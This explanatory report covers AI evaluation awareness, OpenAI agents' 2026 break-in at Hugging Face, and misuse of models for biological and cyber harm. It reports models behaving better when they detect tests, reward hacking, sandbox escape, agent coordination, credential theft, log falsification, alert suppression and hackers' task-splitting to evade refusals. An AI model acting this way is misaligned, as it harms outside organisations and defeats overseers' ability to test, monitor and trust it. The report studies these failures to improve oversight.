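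Williams and colleagues used the first two methods on GPT-5.2. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, later compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the rates they found, which are in the last row:

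| Models | Measure | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | When asked, classifies the session as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| GPT-5.2 | Mentions in its reasoning that its alignment is under test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2 | Reasons about how people oversee or grade it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |
| Six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study | Mention in their reasoning that they are in a test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

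GPT-5.2 could recognise almost any test when asked, but it often didn't say so unprompted. In ordinary tests of mathematics and programming, it never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning. A model can therefore recognise tests much more often than it visibly does so.

Evaluation awareness has increased since early 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put it at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for a later experimental model. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Anthropic looks inside its models and counts the test sessions in which awareness appears to have shaped a particular choice. That share rose from 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect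 of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). These studies measure different things, so their percentages can't be combined into a single trend.

Estimates of how often models recognise tests are probably too low if they are based on the models' written reasoning. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on an online forum, describes a study of model internals in which one of Anthropic's Mythos models recognised tests and changed its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning.

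### How awareness distorts the results

Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes how the model behaves. Researchers can check whether it does by weakening the internal signals associated with recognition. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later experiment on another Claude model, in which suppressing one such signal led to moderately more misbehaviour, while suppressing random signals had much less effect. This difference suggests that the researchers hadn't simply damaged the model.

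*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also did very well on most of the researcher's other traps. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a badly designed grader, and the researcher's impression was that it lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. A developer that tested only with obvious traps would have thought it much more honest than that impression suggests. The work took a couple of days, and the researcher calls it very tentative.

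Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether agents respect warnings they come across during a long task. All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in comparable real use. The models often misunderstood what the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect the warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. This fell to 22.8% when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the task, presumably because it took the warnings for a trick.

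Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them that the task was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. According to Infobae, the researchers acknowledge that they could match tests with real cases only roughly and that six models are a small sample.

In *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026 and also reported by The Decoder, OpenAI accepts that a model's awareness of being tested could lead the company to overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave in real use. OpenAI also says that each generation of models is better at noticing artificial details, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may not seem realistic to the next.

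Since the error can go either way, developers can't correct for it by assuming every model is a little worse than it looks. They would have to measure the effect separately for each model and each kind of test. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 doesn't do this. It says how often awareness shaped a choice, but gives little or no idea whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

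More realistic tests would help, though they may not be enough. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes simulated work inside an AI company. When the simulation contained only ordinary tasks, models could do little better than guess whether a session was real. But when it included an opportunity to sabotage safety research, two Claude models could distinguish it from real use when asked. The opportunity itself may have revealed that it was a test, which would be hard to fix because the test has to include one.

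After its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model had misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

By December, visible misbehaviour had fallen. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But OpenAI's own report on the model, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The improvement may be real, since developers have worked hard to reduce reward hacking, but a low test score can't show whether it is, because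 METR was worried about models that learn to get low scores.

### What tests have found, and what could add to them

Despite these weaknesses, tests regularly find real problems. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in internal tests. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, the company found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) and adjusted it. OpenAI also gives automated auditors large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work and fabricating records without telling the user.

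Finding a dangerous behaviour in a test is much stronger evidence than a clean result. One confirmed case proves that a model can do something harmful, even if the test was unrealistic and the model detected that it was being tested. People who trust testing are right to value it for this reason, and a developer that skips testing will miss problems it could easily have found.

Developers can combine tests with other kinds of evidence. Simulated deployment appears to avoid much of the problem of models recognising tests, at least in chat. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. Developers can also monitor models during training and internal use, when the work is real and there may be no artificial scenario to recognise. Researchers who study model internals can look for test awareness that a model doesn't mention, or suppress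 that awareness and repeat the test, as Anthropic did.

Outside testers bring new ideas and have less incentive to approve a launch. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It adds that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether a model is learning to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

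On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four outside organisations that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes and publishing results.

Combining these methods helps less if they miss the same flaws. If, to take invented numbers, three methods each missed 30% of dangerous flaws independently, fewer than 3% of flaws would get past all three. But a model that recognised all three as tests could defeat them together, and the share getting through would be closer to 30%. Developers would therefore gain more from adding a different kind of evidence, such as a study of the model's internals, than from another set of test questions.

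### Which dangers testing can rule out

Testing can rule out frequent faults in the kinds of work testers have tried. If an agent deletes the wrong file once in a thousand ordinary jobs, 10,000 realistic trials will almost certainly reveal the fault.

Testing can rule out dangers that require abilities far beyond the model's own. No amount of prompting would have enabled GPT-2 to attack a power grid. For a stronger model, this conclusion is justified only if skilled testers have worked on a version without safeguards, made a serious attempt to bring out its abilities and still found that they fell far short of what the danger requires. The testers must also have reason to think that the model was performing as well as it could. As models improve, testing will be able to rule out fewer dangers in this way. In 2025, several developers already could not rule out that their models could give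 meaningful help with biological weapons.

No practical amount of testing can rule out a disaster that occurs once in a billion uses, or a weakness that an attacker finds after months of searching. Testers will also miss harms that arise only when millions of people use a system at once. If a model is capable of serious harm and can recognise tests, good behaviour in those tests doesn't show what it will do in real use. A developer releasing such a model has to limit what it can access, and be able to notice and stop failures that testing missed.

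## Whether failures are caught while the harm is small

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May 2026, more than six weeks before some of them broke into Hugging Face. Staff noticed at the time and saw further signs in June and early July. The incident is therefore a good test of the hope that AI failures start small and people will correct them before they grow.

OpenAI described the attack in a technical report published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the records of about 1,300 agents, but they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not assess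 OpenAI's safeguards or check its report.

### The warnings from May to July

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service had become a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately.

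By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw this happen, so OpenAI knew about the problem in late May, as Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, point out. More warnings followed:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
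- On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package service. The next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.
- On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw that had given the agents control. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet grasp that the agents were communicating with one another.
- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. Within about a day, agents were on the internet again.

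Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The failure to act seems worse. Some people at OpenAI saw the early symptoms that gradual deployment relies on, but each time the company treated them as a technical fault to repair or tolerate. The agents still had impossible tasks, so they kept finding new ways out.

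OpenAI also trained the main model behind the attack during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Agents sometimes earned rewards for finishing tasks by forbidden means. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that unauthorised probing of its systems had become more common as the run went on. A model can therefore learn from a small, uncorrected failure to cause a bigger one. This risk is missing from the hopeful argument about early failures, which is based on the assumption that only people learn from them.

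Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found another missed warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes evidence from him that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, though nothing suggests that they found one then. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May. Its August report says that an agent used somebody's exposed credential that day but doesn't mention the probing.

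### The break-in

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off its safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. By OpenAI's count, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

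In the second week of July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

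The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the rest could learn from the attempt. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached goals which no agent of similar ability would have reached alone. A monitor that checks each agent separately could underestimate what such a group can do.

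The attack was also unnecessary, even for cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and received perfect scores. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool a grader that did not exist, and they searched Hugging Face largely for clues about how it worked. (OpenAI emphasises the search for answers to the tasks. In an automated analysis of 100 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that about 60% mainly sought information about the grader and about 30% mainly sought answers or other agents' records, but they had little time to check this.)

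Early on 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems using credentials that its users had accidentally exposed and flaws in the systems themselves. By the afternoon they were running commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

The agents ran code on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded some private data and four private collections of source code. One agent changed some of that code and submitted it for review, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. Agents also broke into another organisation's workspace at a cloud company and stored stolen material in a stranger's account elsewhere. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face later pieced together more than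 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The attack faded partly by chance. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs. There is no sign that anyone was trying to stop an attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

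### Who noticed, and how fast

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

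OpenAI discovered its role while investigating a different failure. On 19 July, agents in other tests began taking over parts of OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

The alert came promptly, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff did not begin shutting down the tests until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI then blocked the test, cut the research environment off from outside networks and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the main model. It overlooked one little-used version from the same family until 29 July.

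Anthropic had a similar problem and took longer to disclose it. On 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Other cases in 2026 involved Meta's and Google's models during outside testing, and access to Australia's Medicare system. At Britain's AI Security Institute, 10 of 122 test runs involved unsanctioned actions.

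For four of these failures, the delays and the harm were as follows. All times run from the start of the failure.

| Failure | Until the developer knew | Until the public heard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, 26 May | About the same day | Over two months | Misuse of Hugging Face users' credentials |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | 9 days | 5 days from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI | Stolen credentials, private data and source code |
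| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | At most 4 months | 3 to 4 months | Three breaches, and malicious software on 15 systems |
| An OpenAI model reaches the internet, September | 15 minutes | Within days | Limited internet access |

OpenAI noticed the May escape almost as quickly as the September one, but it stopped the work only after the September escape. Detecting an escape quickly is useful only if the developer then acts on what it has learned.

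### How much the developers learned

Several facts support a hopeful reading of these events. Nobody is known to have suffered physical harm, and Hugging Face's own defences ended the intrusion about two days after it began. OpenAI published a long report that included its own embarrassing decisions, such as letting the test continue in June, and it allowed outsiders to read the agents' unedited reasoning. Other developers can learn much more from that detail than they could have from a brief apology.

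The agents also lacked the protections of OpenAI's commercial products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. If that result holds up, the public version of such a model would attack far less often than the incident suggests. The incident still shows what can happen during research, when developers switch these protections off.

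Safeguards did improve. In September, when a model in training found a way onto the internet, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is the strongest evidence that failures can be caught while the harm is small, because the monitoring caught a real escape as it happened.

OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Business Today explains that the company got this figure by replaying the recorded activity. This was easier than catching a new kind of failure, because the engineers already knew what to look for. An earlier alert might also have changed nothing, since staff received one in June, found the cause and let the agents continue.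 OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity unless they can quickly rule out a real problem, and this rule may help more than faster alerts.

Monitoring can also fail. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, and California's attorney general cited this finding when he sued the company, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

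### Why the harm stayed small

Sceptics can accept all of these improvements and still think that people were lucky. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This is reassuring about the agents' aims, but it suggests that something besides Hugging Face's defences helped limit the damage. The agents were looking for information, which they could copy without destroying anything.

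The agents could probably have done more harm. One noticed that a stolen credential would let it restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It wrote that this was outside its task and raised serious ethical risks, and it left the machines alone. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the other agents for permission first.

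This restraint deserves some weight, since it presumably came at least partly from training, and better training could strengthen it. But it was rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many had acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

Agents can also do damage without meaning to. In early July, they crashed OpenAI's package service by using it too heavily. This was a nuisance for OpenAI's researchers, but a similar overload in a hospital's systems could hurt patients.

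The investigators may also not have seen everything. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed a clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries. Wijk and colleagues found these entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them, but OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though the two groups may have been looking at different logs. The agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated grader, not people. Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could have missed subtler ones.

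Similar failures have kept happening. In its first public account of the break-in, OpenAI said it expected such incidents to become more common. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, so there are probably more to find. Writing in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get.

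That last point is speculative, but the parts that involved luck are well documented. The failures of 2026 became visible early, as optimists had predicted, but people corrected them much less reliably. The harm in July would have depended far more on the agents' goals than on OpenAI's ability to stop them, because OpenAI did not know about the break-in for the first nine days.

### Why near misses don't give a probability

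Incidents like these are a poor basis for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. The expected number of catastrophes a year is the number of serious failures a year multiplied by the share of them that become catastrophic. Counting near misses helps to estimate the number of failures but gives very little information about the share that become catastrophic.

California counts 80 incidents at OpenAI, none of which was a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the share of such incidents that turn catastrophic could be anything from zero to about 3.7%. If 80 incidents happened every year, this record would be compatible with about three catastrophes a year (a share of 3.7%) or with one every 12,500 years (a share of one in a million).

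Even this wide range is valid only if the incidents are independent and alike. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were reading one another's messages, so they are closer to one observation than to 700. The models also change, and the record of models that mostly pursued good test scores is weak evidence about a later model that is more capable, has wider access or pursues something else.

The number of known incidents can also rise because a developer has improved its monitoring, even if its models behave no worse than before. A developer that never looks for failures will report none. Ranking companies by their published incidents would therefore put those that search hardest at a disadvantage.

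Statisticians sometimes estimate the chance of a huge loss from the pattern of smaller ones, as insurers do for floods. The trouble is that small differences in the pattern matter enormously. Suppose that 100 AI failures a year each do at least $1 million of damage, and that failures become rarer by a constant factor each time the damage rises tenfold. Failures of larger sizes would then happen this often:

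| Factor for each tenfold rise in damage | At least $10 million | At least $1 billion | At least $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 a year | About 4 a year | Once in 2.4 years |
| 5 | 20 a year | About 4 in 5 years | Once in 31 years |
| 10 | 10 a year | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years |

(All these numbers are invented.) A few years of good data could distinguish the top row from the bottom one. But if people had recorded only a handful of incidents and never worked out how much damage each one did, they could not tell a catastrophe every few years from one every thousand years. The pattern also might not hold for the largest failures. A catastrophe may need a cause that small failures never involve, such as a model that sets out to do harm, or there may be a limit on the damage that small failures never reach.

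### What data would help

Developers could begin by publishing how many runs they examined as well as how many went wrong. The AI Security Institute's figures are useful because they include both numbers. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, though with so few runs the true rate for those tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. This is not an accident rate, because an unsanctioned action may do no harm. But if another group repeated the tests on each new model under the same conditions, people could see whether the rate was rising or falling. OpenAI's figure of 1,200 agents out of "tens of thousands" is much harder to use because the total is so vague.

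Two independent searches of the same records would help estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Suppose that a company's monitors find 40 incidents, outside reviewers find 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The reviewers have found half of the company's 40, so they have probably found about half of all the incidents, which puts the total at around 60. Together the two groups have found 50, leaving about 10 undiscovered. If only 5 incidents appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 240, with 175 undiscovered. The method underestimates the total if both searches tend to miss the same incidents, as they might if some agents are good at hiding.

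Reports should also record how bad each incident could have been by stating what the system had access to, what it could have done with that access, which safeguard stopped it, and how many other safeguards remained. Simply counting incidents doesn't distinguish a failure that a safeguard stopped as planned from a near miss. A report on the Hugging Face attack would have to include that most of the coordinating agents stopped for unexplained reasons, since nobody can rely on that happening again.

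Experiments would provide the most informative evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether the agents would have gone further under different circumstances. Researchers could rebuild the July test in a sealed copy of the systems, change the task so that deleting machines would help, and run it hundreds of times. The more often agents deleted machines, the more likely it would be that the restraint seen in July was luck rather than a reliable safeguard.

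This experiment cannot currently be run on the main model in the attack. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and even the investigators could not question it. Those steps were a sensible way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but researchers can now learn about its limits only from the records of one week in July, or from successors that may behave differently.

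## Whether misuse after release could cause a catastrophe

The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't trying to hurt anyone, but some users of a public AI model will be. Criminals and spies already misuse AI regularly. Misuse can cause a catastrophe only if the model gives someone help they couldn't have got elsewhere, that person has the will and the means to do enormous harm, and the defences against it fail.

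### What a release has to add

A model that only explains what an encyclopaedia already explains does not make anyone more dangerous. A model's abilities should also be compared with those of other AI models. For example, the gap in Fable 5's safeguards mattered little because, by Anthropic's account, much weaker models could write the same attack code.

Few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and most of those who do lack the money, skill or patience. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was an exception in the early 1990s, with plenty of money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to spread disease failed. It turned to nerve gas instead and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Some people think Aum lacked only expertise, which a good AI adviser might have supplied. Others think the difficulty may lie in practical skills that are hard to learn from text, since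 even a rich group with its own scientists could not do the laboratory work.

A skilled attacker can still fail. Suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials, software companies can fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and health services can contain an outbreak.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 20 groups a year seriously try to kill huge numbers of people, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. A catastrophe would then happen about once in 500 years. If AI made each group ten times as likely to succeed, that would become once in 50 years, and if it also doubled the number of groups that try, once in 25. If the starting risk is tiny, multiplying it matters less than it seems, but nobody knows what the starting risk is.

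### What novices achieved with AI in a laboratory

The best public evidence on biology is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

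Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With numbers this small, the difference is not meaningful. But for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might hinder slightly or help considerably.

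Making a weapon would take many tasks, so even a small improvement at each could have a large combined effect. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of five independent tasks by 1.4, success at all five would be more than five times as likely. The trial shows little sign of such compounding. The researchers used their model to estimate a factor of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, when simple multiplication would give about 2.7. One likely reason is that the same few capable people tended to succeed at every task, with or without AI.

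The participants' experience helps explain why AI added so little. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and novices couldn't tell. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

The trial was also too small to answer its main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. With such low success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

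Even a larger trial of the same kind would test only novices using models from the middle of 2025. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, and a trained scientist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. In other ways, the work was easier than a real attack would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

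### What newer models might give trained people

Anthropic's judgement of a newer model is less reassuring. In its June 2026 safety report for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements are compatible, because a model can save a capable team a lot of time without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. But Anthropic both set the threshold and decided whether its model had crossed it.

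In September the company went further. It said that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for today's models "we cannot make that same assurance" (quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*). This doesn't show that the newer models are dangerous, but a reassuring result from 2025 is no longer enough to rule out the risk.

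The same report described five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. One involved a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked this use. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. In another case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's classifiers had kept the scientist from using its more capable models, and the company thought the weaker ones had helped only a little.

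None of the five is a clear case of somebody building a weapon. The same experiments can help scientists prepare for a natural pandemic, and Anthropic withheld the names and details that outsiders would need to judge for themselves. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes an interview in which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that nobody announces a wish to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". The article also mentions a cruder case, in which someone asked Google's Gemini for complete instructions for making biological weapons.

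These cases suggest that novices may not be the main concern. A state laboratory already has the equipment, the materials and the practical skill that most of the trial's participants lacked. It might gain more from AI than an amateur would, but it needs AI less, and governments have strong reasons not to release a disease that could spread to their own people. An accident in such a laboratory may be more likely than a deliberate attack.

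### How hackers have used AI

Evidence about cyberattacks is more direct, because criminals and spies have been using AI in them for some time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more ambitious campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had Claude attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. They passed the work off as legitimate security testing and split it into steps that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Claude also fabricated some results, including passwords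 that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its output.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that within a year this way of working had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from governments to individuals. In one case, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI to rebuild their hacking tools whenever security software recognised them. In another, criminals broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work in an operation that stole access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

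All the cyber cases in that report involved Anthropic's less capable models, and the company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. This is some evidence that the stronger safeguards on those two models work, although the report would not include hackers who went undetected.

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete without help was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, it found that the newest models were ahead of that trend. At the 2025 rate, the tasks would become about eight times as long within two years. Test tasks usually lack defenders who are watching and fighting back, so these figures are better evidence of what models can do than of how often real attacks will succeed.

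The attacks Anthropic describes are serious crimes, mainly theft, spying and extortion. The closest to physical harm involved criminals who claimed they could control the charging current of electric cars in people's homes. The 2017 NotPetya attack, often called the most expensive cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, at most a tenth of Buhl and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophe.

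Cyberattacks would probably have done more damage if skilled attackers had a stronger motive to cause it. Criminals want victims who can pay, and governments that could shut down another country's power grid have to fear retaliation. People who want to destroy have usually lacked the skill. Anthropic now says that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and if it is right, AI could give that skill to people who have nothing to lose. In the cases so far, less skilled people have stolen more data, but nobody has wrecked equipment that takes weeks to replace, which the power grid scenario requires.

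### What a developer can still do after release

A developer that runs its model as a service can respond to misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026 and used what it learned to update the classifiers that look for dangerous users. It also lists several safeguards against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons, including real-time classifiers, later monitoring, access limits and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Developers could restrict access to Mythos Preview and to GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions only because they kept the weights private.

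People can get around these controls. The operator behind the blocked grant application used new identities to regain access after Anthropic banned it. Another attacker used a stolen AI account key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. Bans still slow attackers down and give the developer a record of what people tried to do.

A developer that has published its weights can do none of this. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually withdrawn from its official source, but copies still circulate.

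Later improvements to safeguards don't help much either. A service can add a better safeguard for every user overnight, but anyone who wants to misuse a published model will keep the old copy. That copy may even become more dangerous over time, because people can train it further and connect it to better tools. Anthropic notes that hacking frameworks that automate much of an attack are already free to download.

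How long the danger lasts depends partly on the kind of harm. A model becomes much less useful to hackers once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find, even if the hackers keep it forever. Protecting people from disease is harder, because a new vaccine takes months at best and may not reach everyone. A model that could really help someone start a pandemic might therefore remain dangerous for decades.

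Safeguards on a service also lose much of their value if a rejected user can go elsewhere. Suppose that 1,000 people a year want help with a serious attack, and that a service stops 990 of them. If an equally capable model is available to download, those 990 can use that instead. In a similar case, the intermediary platform involved in the grant application automatically passed requests that Claude refused to other models with looser safeguards.

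### How far behind the published models are

Restricting the best models therefore helps for only a limited time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that models with open weights were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months. Epoch AI used different methods for the two estimates, so the gap may not have shrunk that much.

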